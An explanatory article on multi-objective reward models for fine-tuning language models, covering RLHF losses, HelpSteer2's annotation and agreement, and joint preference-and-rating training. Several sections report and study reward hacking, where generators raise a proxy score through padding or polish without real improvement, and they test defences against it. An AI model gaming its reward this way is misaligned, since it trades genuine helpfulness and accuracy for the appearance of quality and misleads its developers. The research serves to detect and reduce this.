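# Multi-objective reward models for fine-tuning language models

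## Reward models and why some score several attributes

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. That training makes it fluent, but continuing web text is a different task from answering a question well. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a signal closer to what users want. The signal often comes from a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that stands in for human judgement. The model that writes the responses is called the generator, or the policy in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by rewarding its outputs.

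A conventional reward model returns one score, while a multi-objective reward model returns several, each for a named quality such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. A further rule combines these attribute scores into the single number used for training. Scoring attributes separately is meant to avoid the problems of a single score, which are easiest to see in the standard procedure.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

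*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, describes the procedure that most later work follows. It is generally called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, across about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained the reward model on pairs of responses taken from these rankings, with a ranking of nine responses yielding 36 pairs. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned GPT-3 further on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model to score every response. Labellers preferred the outputs of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

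The reward model is itself a language model, except that its final layer outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token. It learns by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response people preferred, and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The reward model's score for a response is $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ are the parameters that training adjusts. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that people prefer $y_w$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the data, and the logarithm is natural.

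If the preferred response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the gap is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, and the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. A tie gives a loss of 0.69. The loss is also steeper where the reward model has the order wrong, so those pairs change the parameters more.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1, so the scale has no natural zero, and Ouyang et al. shifted their model's scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero. The label records only which response the annotator preferred, so an annotator who chooses a response for its accuracy and one who chooses it for its layout produce the same label.

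### Training the generator

The generator then trains to raise its average score, less a charge for drifting away from where it began:

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The generator with parameters $\phi$ is $\pi_\phi$, and $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the generator from before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\phi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over responses that the current generator writes. It is zero when the two models' distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$,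 a response that is four times as probable under the current generator as under the reference loses $0.1 \times \log 4$, about 0.14, from its reward.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable mainly on the kind of response it was trained on. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of openly released chat models, warns that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly once the generator's responses change, so Meta collected new comparisons in weekly batches.

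Researchers in this field commonly use four methods to train a language model on a reward or a set of preferences. Most of the reinforcement learning methods among them rely on the advantage, which is a sampled response's score minus some baseline. Training makes the response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

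**PPO** (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the expected reward, and uses this prediction as its baseline. It also clips each update so that the generator gains nothing from changing a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one step.

**GRPO** (Group Relative Policy Optimization) removes the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the rest of the group. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) credit it with reducing PPO's memory use and making it possible to train for mathematical reasoning, in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*.

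**Best-of-n** generates *n* responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing any parameters. The selection still moves the output away from the reference, by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for *n* = 16. Meta also fine-tuned its generator on the selected responses, a variant called rejection sampling.

**DPO** (Direct Preference Optimization) does not use a separate reward model. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that the best possible generator for the objective above satisfies $r(x,y) = \beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When this expression is substituted into the Bradley–Terry loss, the prompt term cancels, so the generator can be trained directly on the preference pairs.

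### Accuracy, reward hacking and verifiers

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the better response higher. Guessing gets 50%. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues reached 72.4% when tested on the preferences of labellers who had supplied their training data, and 69.6% on those of new labellers. These figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the training labellers agreed with one another. Accuracy also depends heavily on how much the responses differ in quality. Meta's helpfulness model scored 80.7% on helpfulness pairs in which annotators had marked one response "significantly better" and 54.7% on pairs in which they saw hardly any difference.

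Training then raises the probability of whatever scores well, including responses that the reward model overrates. In reward hacking, the score rises without the improvement it is meant to measure. To measure this effect without paying for huge numbers of human judgements, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. Under both PPO and best-of-n, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient). The gold score therefore peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns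 to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$.

In these PPO runs, the KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not measurably raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods too, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality.

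Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, link how far a reward can safely be optimized to the amount of preference data. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, so the budget should grow only with the logarithm of the data. Their experiments used from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase over which $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises from about 2.5 to 3.6. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and selected or reweighted existing responses, so they did not test the result with human judges or an actual fine-tuning run.

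A verifier avoids part of the problem by checking a response against something outside the reward model, such as a known answer to a sum, unit tests for a program, or documents from a search. Wu (2025) notes in *Sailing by the Stars* that "verifier" can also mean any reward model. The narrower sense is worth keeping because a learned score predicts what people would approve of, and people fairly often approve of false statements.

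### What a single score hides

Take the question of when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon. One response reads "20 July 1969." Another says, in a graceful paragraph about the Sea of Tranquility and the lunar module's dwindling fuel, that the landing took place on 16 July, which was the date of the launch. With invented scores from 0 to 4, the two might compare like this:

| Response | Correctness | Fluency | Elaboration | Total |
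|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse, right date | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Polished, wrong date | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

A reward model that outputs only a total score can rate a plain, accurate response and a polished, less accurate one as equal. A language model trained on this total can raise its score by correcting a factual error or by adding a stylistic flourish, and adding the flourish is usually easier.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate 900 outputs overall from 1 to 5 and another group check the same outputs for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In a second experiment, the researchers prompted models to sound more or less confident and checked a sample of the responses by hand. The crowdworkers missed factual errors at every confidence level,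 and missed more when the response sounded confident.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed a dataset in which 1,396 participants first said how much various qualities mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. On average, participants put the importance of factuality at 88.7 out of 100. Yet length, formatting and refusal wording tracked their ratings at least as closely as text-based measures of the stated qualities did. Those measures are crude, and the gap between stated priorities and ratings narrows with better ones. Participants who valued a quality highly did favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it.

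Reward models can exaggerate such leanings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that they favour jargon and vague answers more than people do, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that appending a higher stated confidence to the same response raises its score. A single score does not make these biases inevitable. In a small demonstration in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a one-score model gave its highest score for the capital of Italy to the bare answer "Rome" and a lower score when a false nickname followed. But that question is very easy, and on a harder one nobody could tell from the score alone whether it reflected accuracy or polish.

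### The hopes placed in several scores

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* for scoring attributes separately. In their hypothetical example, a reward model gives a response a high score, 40% of which is due to helpfulness and 60% to length. Anyone who can see that split can identify the problem and change the weights so that only helpfulness counts. Separate scores should also make reward hacking easier to detect and prevent, because a generator that merely pads its answers would raise the length score and leave the others unchanged.

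These claims still need testing, and there are early reasons to doubt them. The argument about padding requires the scores to move independently, but Wang and colleagues report that most of their attribute scores correlate highly with verbosity. Adjusting one weight may also just shift the problem elsewhere. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting a reward model for one bias redirects the pressure of training onto others. A "correctness" score is also only as good as the ratings behind it, and raters can let a bad impression of one quality affect their rating of another. When Hosking and colleagues included responses that belonged to a different prompt, crowdworkers marked them down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

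### From two kinds of data to many ratings

Researchers first separated attributes in the training data. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately. Some crowdworkers asked for help and chose the better response; others tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful one. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, as one would expect if the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the most harmful. Training on both sets fixed this, but the model still gave a single score.

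For *Llama 2*, Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and merged their scores by a fixed rule. Specializing helped more with helpfulness than with safety. The helpfulness model judged 63.2% of helpfulness pairs correctly, compared with 56.2% for the safety model, but on safety pairs the safety model led by only 64.5% to 62.8%. Meta explained that the two aims conflict and would confuse a single model. Anthropic's success with mixed data suggests that large models, at least, can avoid this confusion.

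In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators ranked each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For a prompt asking how to become a serial killer, the fuller and better organised response ranks higher on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness. A single preference label would not have recorded that conflict. From 2023 onwards, datasets such as HelpSteer and UltraFeedback were built from separate ratings of each response on several attributes, rather than from comparisons between two responses.

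## Rating responses on several attributes and training a model on the ratings

To learn separate scores for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities, a reward model needs training responses rated on each one. These ratings are expensive to collect and hard to make consistent. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-documented public dataset from NVIDIA, with ratings of two responses to each of 10,681 prompts.

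### How HelpSteer2 collected its ratings

Annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness is an overall judgement of quality. Correctness covers factual mistakes and missing information, while coherence covers clarity and consistency. Complexity and verbosity describe a response but don't measure its quality. Complexity ranges from words a child would understand to the language of an expert, and verbosity is length relative to what the prompt called for.

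More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. The team removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code, which its annotators could not judge. NVIDIA's own models wrote about 86% of the responses, and the rest came from the open model Mixtral and from human writers. The two responses to each prompt always came from different sources.

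About 1,000 people in the United States rated the responses, with at least three people rating each one. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response. Each annotator scored both responses to a prompt in sequence, which made it easier to calibrate the scores so that a much better response would get a much higher number. The team then kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped annotators who often disagreed with others. It also removed the 10% or so of samples where helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. In total, the team discarded about half of all annotations.

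The original dataset, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), was larger but less carefully checked. About 200 annotators rated its 37,120 responses, with only one annotator per response. All the responses came from one 43-billion-parameter model.

### How far the annotators agreed

*HelpSteer2* measures agreement with a quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared difference between two annotators' ratings}}{\text{mean squared difference expected by chance}}$$

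A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Because the formula squares the differences, a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

| Attribute | Agreement at first | Before the final filter | Final agreement | Mean score | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 2.87 | 1.27 | 1 |
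| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.060 |

The final agreement of 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness is partly due to the filtering, which selected ratings for agreement. Two people rating a new response would probably agree less. The filtering also removes the responses people disagreed about most from the reward model's training data.

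Coherence has a much lower kappa, even though a rough calculation from the standard deviations suggests that two annotators typically differed by a little under one point on it, about the same as on helpfulness. The kappa is lower because nearly all the responses were coherent, with a mean rating of 3.64 out of 4, so there was little real variation to agree about. A reward model can learn little from these ratings, because the noise in them is about as large as the differences between responses.

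### Whether correctness and helpfulness are separate measurements

In HelpSteer2, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0.943, so either rating accounts for 89% of the variance in the other. In the first HelpSteer, the correlation was 0.85. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to better models generating the responses. Once nearly every response is coherent, they argue, helpfulness depends more on accuracy. That is plausible, but the two ratings also overlap for other reasons.

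The correctness scale already covers much of what people mean by "helpful". The guidelines call the attribute "Correctness/Completeness", and a response that ignores the task gets a 0 for correctness even if everything in it is true. The two ratings differ in one example from the guidelines, a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The response "No" gets 4 on both scales, while a full sentence with the same answer gets 4 for correctness and 3 for helpfulness.

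Annotators also seem to have carried errors between their helpfulness and correctness ratings. The final filter was based only on disagreements over helpfulness, yet it raised agreement on correctness by almost as much (0.078, against 0.085 for helpfulness). Agreement on complexity and verbosity barely changed.

The size of the correlation also suggests that the two ratings share errors. If each final rating averages three annotators whose individual agreement is 0.79, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of the average at about 0.92. Two ratings with that reliability and unrelated errors should correlate at 0.92 at most, even if they measured exactly the same quality, but the actual correlation is slightly higher. This estimate is rough, but it fits the finding of Hosking and colleagues that raters mark irrelevant responses down for factual errors.

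The first HelpSteer dataset shows a similar pattern. A regression on the other four attributes explains 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone would explain 72.7%, the square of its correlation with helpfulness, so coherence, complexity and verbosity add almost nothing.

*HelpSteer* also describes an experiment that might have separated helpfulness from correctness. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on responses labelled with attribute scores, leaving out one attribute at a time, and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Leaving out helpfulness raised the score from 0.561 to 0.575, and leaving out correctness lowered it to 0.547. Leaving out coherence, complexity or verbosity lowered it further, to 0.522 for verbosity. If the correctness labels had contained distinct information about truth, removing them should have lowered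 the score most.

A correctness score learned from these ratings is therefore close to a second helpfulness score, so giving it more weight may not make the generator more factual.

### Facts nobody could check, and ratings written by AI

Annotators sometimes could not tell whether a response was true. HelpSteer2's guidelines gave them a box marked "Not confident/Unsure" for when they could not verify key information, but they still rated correctness from 0 to 4. The reward model is trained on that rating and not on the box. If none of the three annotators could check a claim, the rating reflects how plausible the claim looked. The guidelines did discourage invention in one case, by telling annotators to rank a response that declined to answer because it lacked internet access above one that made up facts.

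Ratings can also come from a language model. UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, consists of ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) lists about 240,000 data points in it, with scores for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and overall quality. That is more than ten times the size of HelpSteer2.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* objects to using GPT-4's ratings because the model's biases are poorly understood and often no human has checked the ratings. It also objects that OpenAI's terms forbid using the output to develop competing models. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that a reward model can learn the rater's biases and pass them on to the generator.

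Zhang and colleagues' results do not show which source of ratings is better. They trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on RewardBench, which measures accuracy on 2,985 pairs of responses. With Gemma-2B as the base model, HelpSteer2 gave 55.8% and UltraFeedback 50.6%, which they cite as evidence for human ratings. With the larger Mistral-7B, the order reversed, with 66.0% for HelpSteer2 and 76.3% for UltraFeedback. The datasets also differ in size and prompts, so neither result isolates the effect of human ratings.

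### From ratings to a reward model

The reward model reads the prompt and the response as one text. At each token, a language model produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. The hidden state at the last token of the response can therefore draw on the whole exchange. Call it $h(x,y)$. A linear layer with one output per attribute turns it into scores, and training minimises the squared error against the human ratings:

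$$\hat r_k(x,y) = w_k^\top h(x,y) + b_k, \qquad L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(\hat r_k(x_i,y_i) - r_{ik}\big)^2$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is the rating of response $i$ on attribute $k$, $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and offset of that attribute's output, and $N$ is the number of rated responses.

Suppose annotators give the polished response that misdated the Moon landing a 1 for helpfulness, 0 for correctness, 4 for coherence, and 2 each for complexity and verbosity. An untrained model might predict 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2. The errors are 2, 3, 0, 0 and 0, and the squared errors add up to a loss of $4 + 9 = 13$. The update lowers the helpfulness and correctness predictions, and the other three attributes contribute nothing to it.

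Regression on ratings also gives the scores a fixed scale. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, and Wang and colleagues point out that the offset can differ between prompts, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 2 on another. Regression fixes the offset because a rating of 4 is supposed to mean the same thing for every prompt. This helps PPO most, since the offset cancels within GRPO's groups.

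On RewardBench, the HelpSteer2 model built on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8%. Training the same base model on other datasets gave lower scores of 79.1% with Open Assistant, 73.9% with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and 66.1% with the first HelpSteer. A version built on NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter base model scored 92.0% and led the benchmark's public ranking in June 2024.

These figures are somewhat inflated because the team combined the ratings into a single score using the weights that worked best on RewardBench itself. For the 70B model, the weights were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity.

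The careful annotation and the more varied, stronger responses in HelpSteer2 probably contributed more to its model's score than the regression loss did. The first HelpSteer dataset used the same five attributes and had more rated responses, but its model scored nearly 23 points lower. *HelpSteer2* credits much of the result to regression, arguing that a model that predicts verbosity explicitly is less likely to confuse it with quality.

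### What a preference label discards

Developers often convert ratings into preferences, because methods such as DPO need pairs. The conversion labels the response with the higher rating as preferred. On a scale from 1 to 5, it treats these cases as follows:

| Rating of A | Rating of B | Label | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | B preferred | B is far better |
| 2 | 3 | B preferred | B is only slightly better |
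| 4 | 5 | B preferred | Both responses are good |
| 3 | 3 | None | The whole pair |

The NVIDIA team turned HelpSteer2's training data into preferences by comparing the helpfulness ratings in each pair of responses. It dropped ties, which left 7,221 of about 10,100 pairs.

If a reward model scores B one point above A, the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.31 for both of the first two rows, and training pushes the scores further apart by the same amount. Under squared error, a one-point gap is right for ratings of 2 and 3 but three points too small for ratings of 1 and 5. Dorka makes the related complaint that preference training penalises a good response that narrowly lost to an excellent one as if it were a very bad response.

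One compromise keeps the preference loss but requires a wider score gap when the ratings differ more. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses and the margin $m$ comes from the difference in ratings. Zhang and colleagues report that the margin raised Gemma-2B's RewardBench accuracy by about two points and lowered Mistral-7B's by two to six, depending on the amount of data.

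One advantage of preferences is that a strict annotator and a lenient one may agree on which response is better even if they never give the same rating. The extra information in ratings is useful only if it outweighs the extra noise, and there is little direct evidence that it does. Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback in both forms. The version trained on preferences scored 52.9% on RewardBench and the version trained on ratings scored 50.0%, so neither did much better than guessing.

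### Cheaper and more detailed designs

Training the 70B HelpSteer2 reward model took 64 node-hours on nodes of eight H100 chips or their equivalent. A reward model can also be much smaller. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used RoBERTa-base, a small text encoder, to predict politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. They trained it with squared error on about 7,000 examples, and its predictions explained 85% of the variance in held-out ratings. Some of that variance lies between prompts, so a model could do well on this measure partly by learning which prompts tend to draw bad responses, and still be poor at ranking several responses to the same prompt, which GRPO requires. Li and colleagues evaluated their trained generators with the same reward model, so the improvements they report on all four attributes do not show whether the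 model's scores were accurate.

Another way to save computation is to freeze the large language model, known as the backbone, and train only the output layers, or heads. The hidden states then never change, so a developer can compute them once and reuse them. The approach works only if the hidden states already contain the relevant information. Dorka made this more likely by starting from a backbone that other researchers had trained as a Bradley–Terry reward model.

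#### A transformer head for each objective

A single linear layer may be too simple to extract a subtle quality from a frozen backbone. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) wanted to score the questions reviewers ask about scientific papers. Experts annotated 572 question-paper pairs, giving a separate yes or no for whether the question demanded effort to answer, whether it cited evidence from the paper, and whether it was grounded in the paper's content.

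The reward model IntelliReward keeps OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b frozen and pools the hidden states of its last 50 output tokens into one vector of 2,880 numbers. Each of the three criteria has its own small transformer, which splits the vector into segments, combines information across them and outputs a yes or no. The reward is the number of yeses. Training minimised the sum of the three classification losses and took less than half an hour on one GPU.

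The transformer heads reached an average accuracy of 72%. Ordinary feed-forward heads reached 67% at best, and training the backbone as well as the transformer heads added only one percentage point. Sharma and colleagues also tried the simplest alternative, prompting a language model to score each criterion. GPT-5 got 53%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 37% and GPT-4.1 32%. Fine-tuning Gemini on the annotations raised its accuracy to 53%.

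An accuracy of 32% on a yes-or-no question is worse than a coin toss, so the prompted models must have been systematically wrong, most likely by approving questions that the experts rejected. The experts said no far more often than yes. Judging by the average scores they gave to each source of questions, always answering no would be right about 75% of the time, which is more accurate than IntelliReward. That figure would be lower if the test questions were better than the annotated set as a whole.

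IntelliReward can still be useful as a reward if it ranks questions well. Human judges gave 0.66 out of 3 to questions from a 32-billion-parameter generator trained to maximize its scores, compared with 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.80 for OpenAI's o3 and 1.57 for human reviewers.

#### Predicting a distribution of ratings

Squared error has a drawback when people disagree. If half the raters give a response 0 and the other half give it 4, the prediction with the lowest loss is 2, a rating nobody gave. Dorka predicts the distribution instead, by estimating 19 quantiles for every attribute, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Each quantile $\tau$ has its own loss for a rating $r$ and a prediction $q$:

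$$\ell_\tau(r,q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(r-q) & \text{if } r \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-r) & \text{if } r < q \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.9$, a prediction adds 0.9 to the loss if it is one point too low and 0.1 if it is one point too high. The loss is therefore lowest at a value that 90% of ratings fall below. For the divided raters above, the low quantiles would be 0 and the high ones 4.

The quantile model predicts 19 attributes from eight datasets, including HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. It scored 91.2% on RewardBench, compared with 90.8% for ArmoRM, which has a base model of the same size but predicts one number per attribute. Dorka suspects that the quantile model handles conflicting annotations better, but the difference is small, and the training data is poorly suited to testing the idea because it mostly has one final score per response.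 The spread that the model learns therefore mostly reflects variation between similar responses, rather than disagreement between annotators about the same response. Dorka leaves training on raw, conflicting ratings to future work.

A distribution over rewards makes it possible to train a generator to avoid risk. Dorka replaces the expected reward with an expected utility, the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$, which falls more for a low $r$ than it rises for a high one. With $\lambda = 1$, a response that certainly scores 0.5 has an expected utility of −0.61, while one that is equally likely to score 0 or 1 has −0.68. Training therefore favours the first response, although both have the same expected reward.

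In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter generator, the risk-averse reward raised the lowest reward quantiles and left the expected reward about the same. Those quantiles came from the same reward model that supplied the training signal, so the experiment does not show whether people would have found fewer terrible responses.

### Learning from ratings and preferences together

Preference pairs are much more plentiful than careful attribute ratings, and Zhang and colleagues propose a way to use both. Their model, SMORM, has one backbone and two linear heads. One head learns a single score from preferences, and the other learns attribute scores from ratings:

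$$\min_{\theta,\,w_S,\,w_M}\; -\mathbb{E}_{D_S}\Big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top(f_\theta(x,y_w)-f_\theta(x,y_l))\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{D_M}\big\|w_M^\top f_\theta(x,y)-\mathbf{r}\big\|^2$$

The backbone's final hidden state is $f_\theta(x,y)$, and $w_S$ and $w_M$ are the weights of the preference head and the attribute head. $D_S$ contains the preference pairs, and $D_M$ contains the rated responses, each with a list of ratings $\mathbf{r}$. The two datasets need not share any prompts. Since both losses adjust $\theta$, training each head changes the features the other uses. After training, a developer can use the preference head's score, the average of the attribute scores, or the mean of those two values.

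#### What the theorems establish

The first theorem says that a high preference score puts a floor under the attribute scores. Let $r_s$ be the preference head's score and $r_m$ the plain average of the $K$ attribute scores. Then for every prompt and response,

$$r_m(x,y) \ge c\,r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The hidden states have a bounded length.
- The matrices $\Sigma_S = \mathbb{E}[(f_w - f_l)(f_w - f_l)^\top]$, taken over preference pairs, and $\Sigma_M = \mathbb{E}[ff^\top]$, taken over rated responses, are positive definite. Roughly, the hidden states must vary in every direction.
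- Attribute ratings tend, on balance, to rise in the direction that separates preferred from rejected responses. With $\mu_S = \mathbb{E}[f_w - f_l]$ and $C_M = \mathbb{E}[f\mathbf{r}^\top]$, the entries of $\alpha = \mu_S^\top\Sigma_M^{-1}C_M$ must add up to zero or more.

The slope $c$ is the sum of those entries divided by $K\mu_S^\top\Sigma_S^{-1}\mu_S$.

The proof first replaces the preference loss with a squared error. Zhang and colleagues argue that this does not change the direction of the solution, although that does not hold for every distribution of data. The best heads are then $w_S = \Sigma_S^{-1}\mu_S$ and $w_M = \Sigma_M^{-1}C_M$. The proof splits the attribute head into a part aligned with the preference head, which contributes $c\,r_s$, and a remainder. Because the hidden states are bounded, the remainder's contribution cannot exceed some constant, which gives $\varepsilon$.

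The theorem only guarantees a minimum average attribute score for a given preference score, so a response with a higher preference score can still have a lower average. For example, if $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a response with a preference score of 2 has an average of at least 0.7, and one with a preference score of 1 has an average of at least 0.2. Their actual averages could be 0.8 and 1.5. The theorem also does not guarantee that $\varepsilon$ is small, and the same split works for any two linear heads on shared features, even if they were not trained together. The average gives verbosity and complexity as much weight as correctness, so a high minimum does not guarantee an accurate response.

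A second theorem comes closer to explaining why joint training might help. According to the theorem, given enough data, both heads have a lower expected squared error than if each had been trained alone. Each kind of label adds information about the shared parameters and so reduces the random variation in their estimates. The argument assumes that the model can fit both kinds of label without systematic error. Biased ratings would break that assumption, and the shared backbone could then spread the bias to the preference head.

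#### Tests on unfamiliar prompts

Most earlier work on reward hacking tested reward models on the same kind of prompts they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on HelpSteer2 ratings and Skywork, a set of 80,000 preference pairs, then optimised generators on prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback. They used Gemma-2B as both the generator and the base of the reward models. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It had 7 billion parameters and was trained on all of Unified-Feedback. They ran PPO without a KL penalty and best-of-n with up to 405 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5.

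Two existing defences against reward hacking gave mixed results. With GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text, the gold score rose under PPO but fell under best-of-n as the number of samples grew. With ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length, the gold score rose modestly under best-of-n but fell under PPO.

The researchers also trained a preference model and an attribute model separately and averaged their scores. This combination beat GRM and ODIN in both tests, but under best-of-n it did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model was weak. Adding attribute scores to a good reward model can make it less accurate. For example, if the preference model correctly scores two responses 0.6 and 0.4, but the attribute model scores them 0.2 and 0.8, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse response gets the higher score.

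SMORM had the highest gold scores under both methods. Its preference head alone did about as well as both heads together, which suggests that the ratings helped by shaping the backbone during training and that the attribute scores were hardly needed afterwards. When the reward models were built on Mistral-7B, SMORM again scored highest, but the preference-only model and GRM showed no clear reward hacking either. Reward hacking may be worse with small reward models.

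Zhang and colleagues also used SMORM's attribute head to measure how training had changed the generators. Training against the preference-only model raised complexity and verbosity but lowered helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Training against SMORM's preference head raised all five. Because these measurements come from SMORM itself, they are weak evidence that it made the better generator. In a more independent check, GPT-4o compared responses to 500 prompts. It preferred the SMORM-trained generator to the one trained on the preference-only model in 71% to 76% of comparisons, and to the GRM-trained one in 66% to 70%.

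#### Why the attribute model was weak

Part of the weakness came from the scores for style. Some pairs in RM-Bench, another test of reward models, share a style and differ only in content, so their complexity scores should be almost equal. In a model trained only on HelpSteer2, the difference in complexity scores had a variance of 1.29, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness, so random variation in complexity scores could decide which response won. After joint training, the variances fell to 0.11 for complexity and 0.62 for helpfulness, and the average helpfulness gap in favour of the better response rose from 0.08 to 0.43.

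Joint training also raised accuracy on RewardBench in every setting below:

| Base model and data | Preferences only | Joint, preference head | Ratings only | Joint, attribute head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | 64.2% | 71.0% | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-2B, 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | 68.2% | 72.8% | 50.6% | 63.6% |
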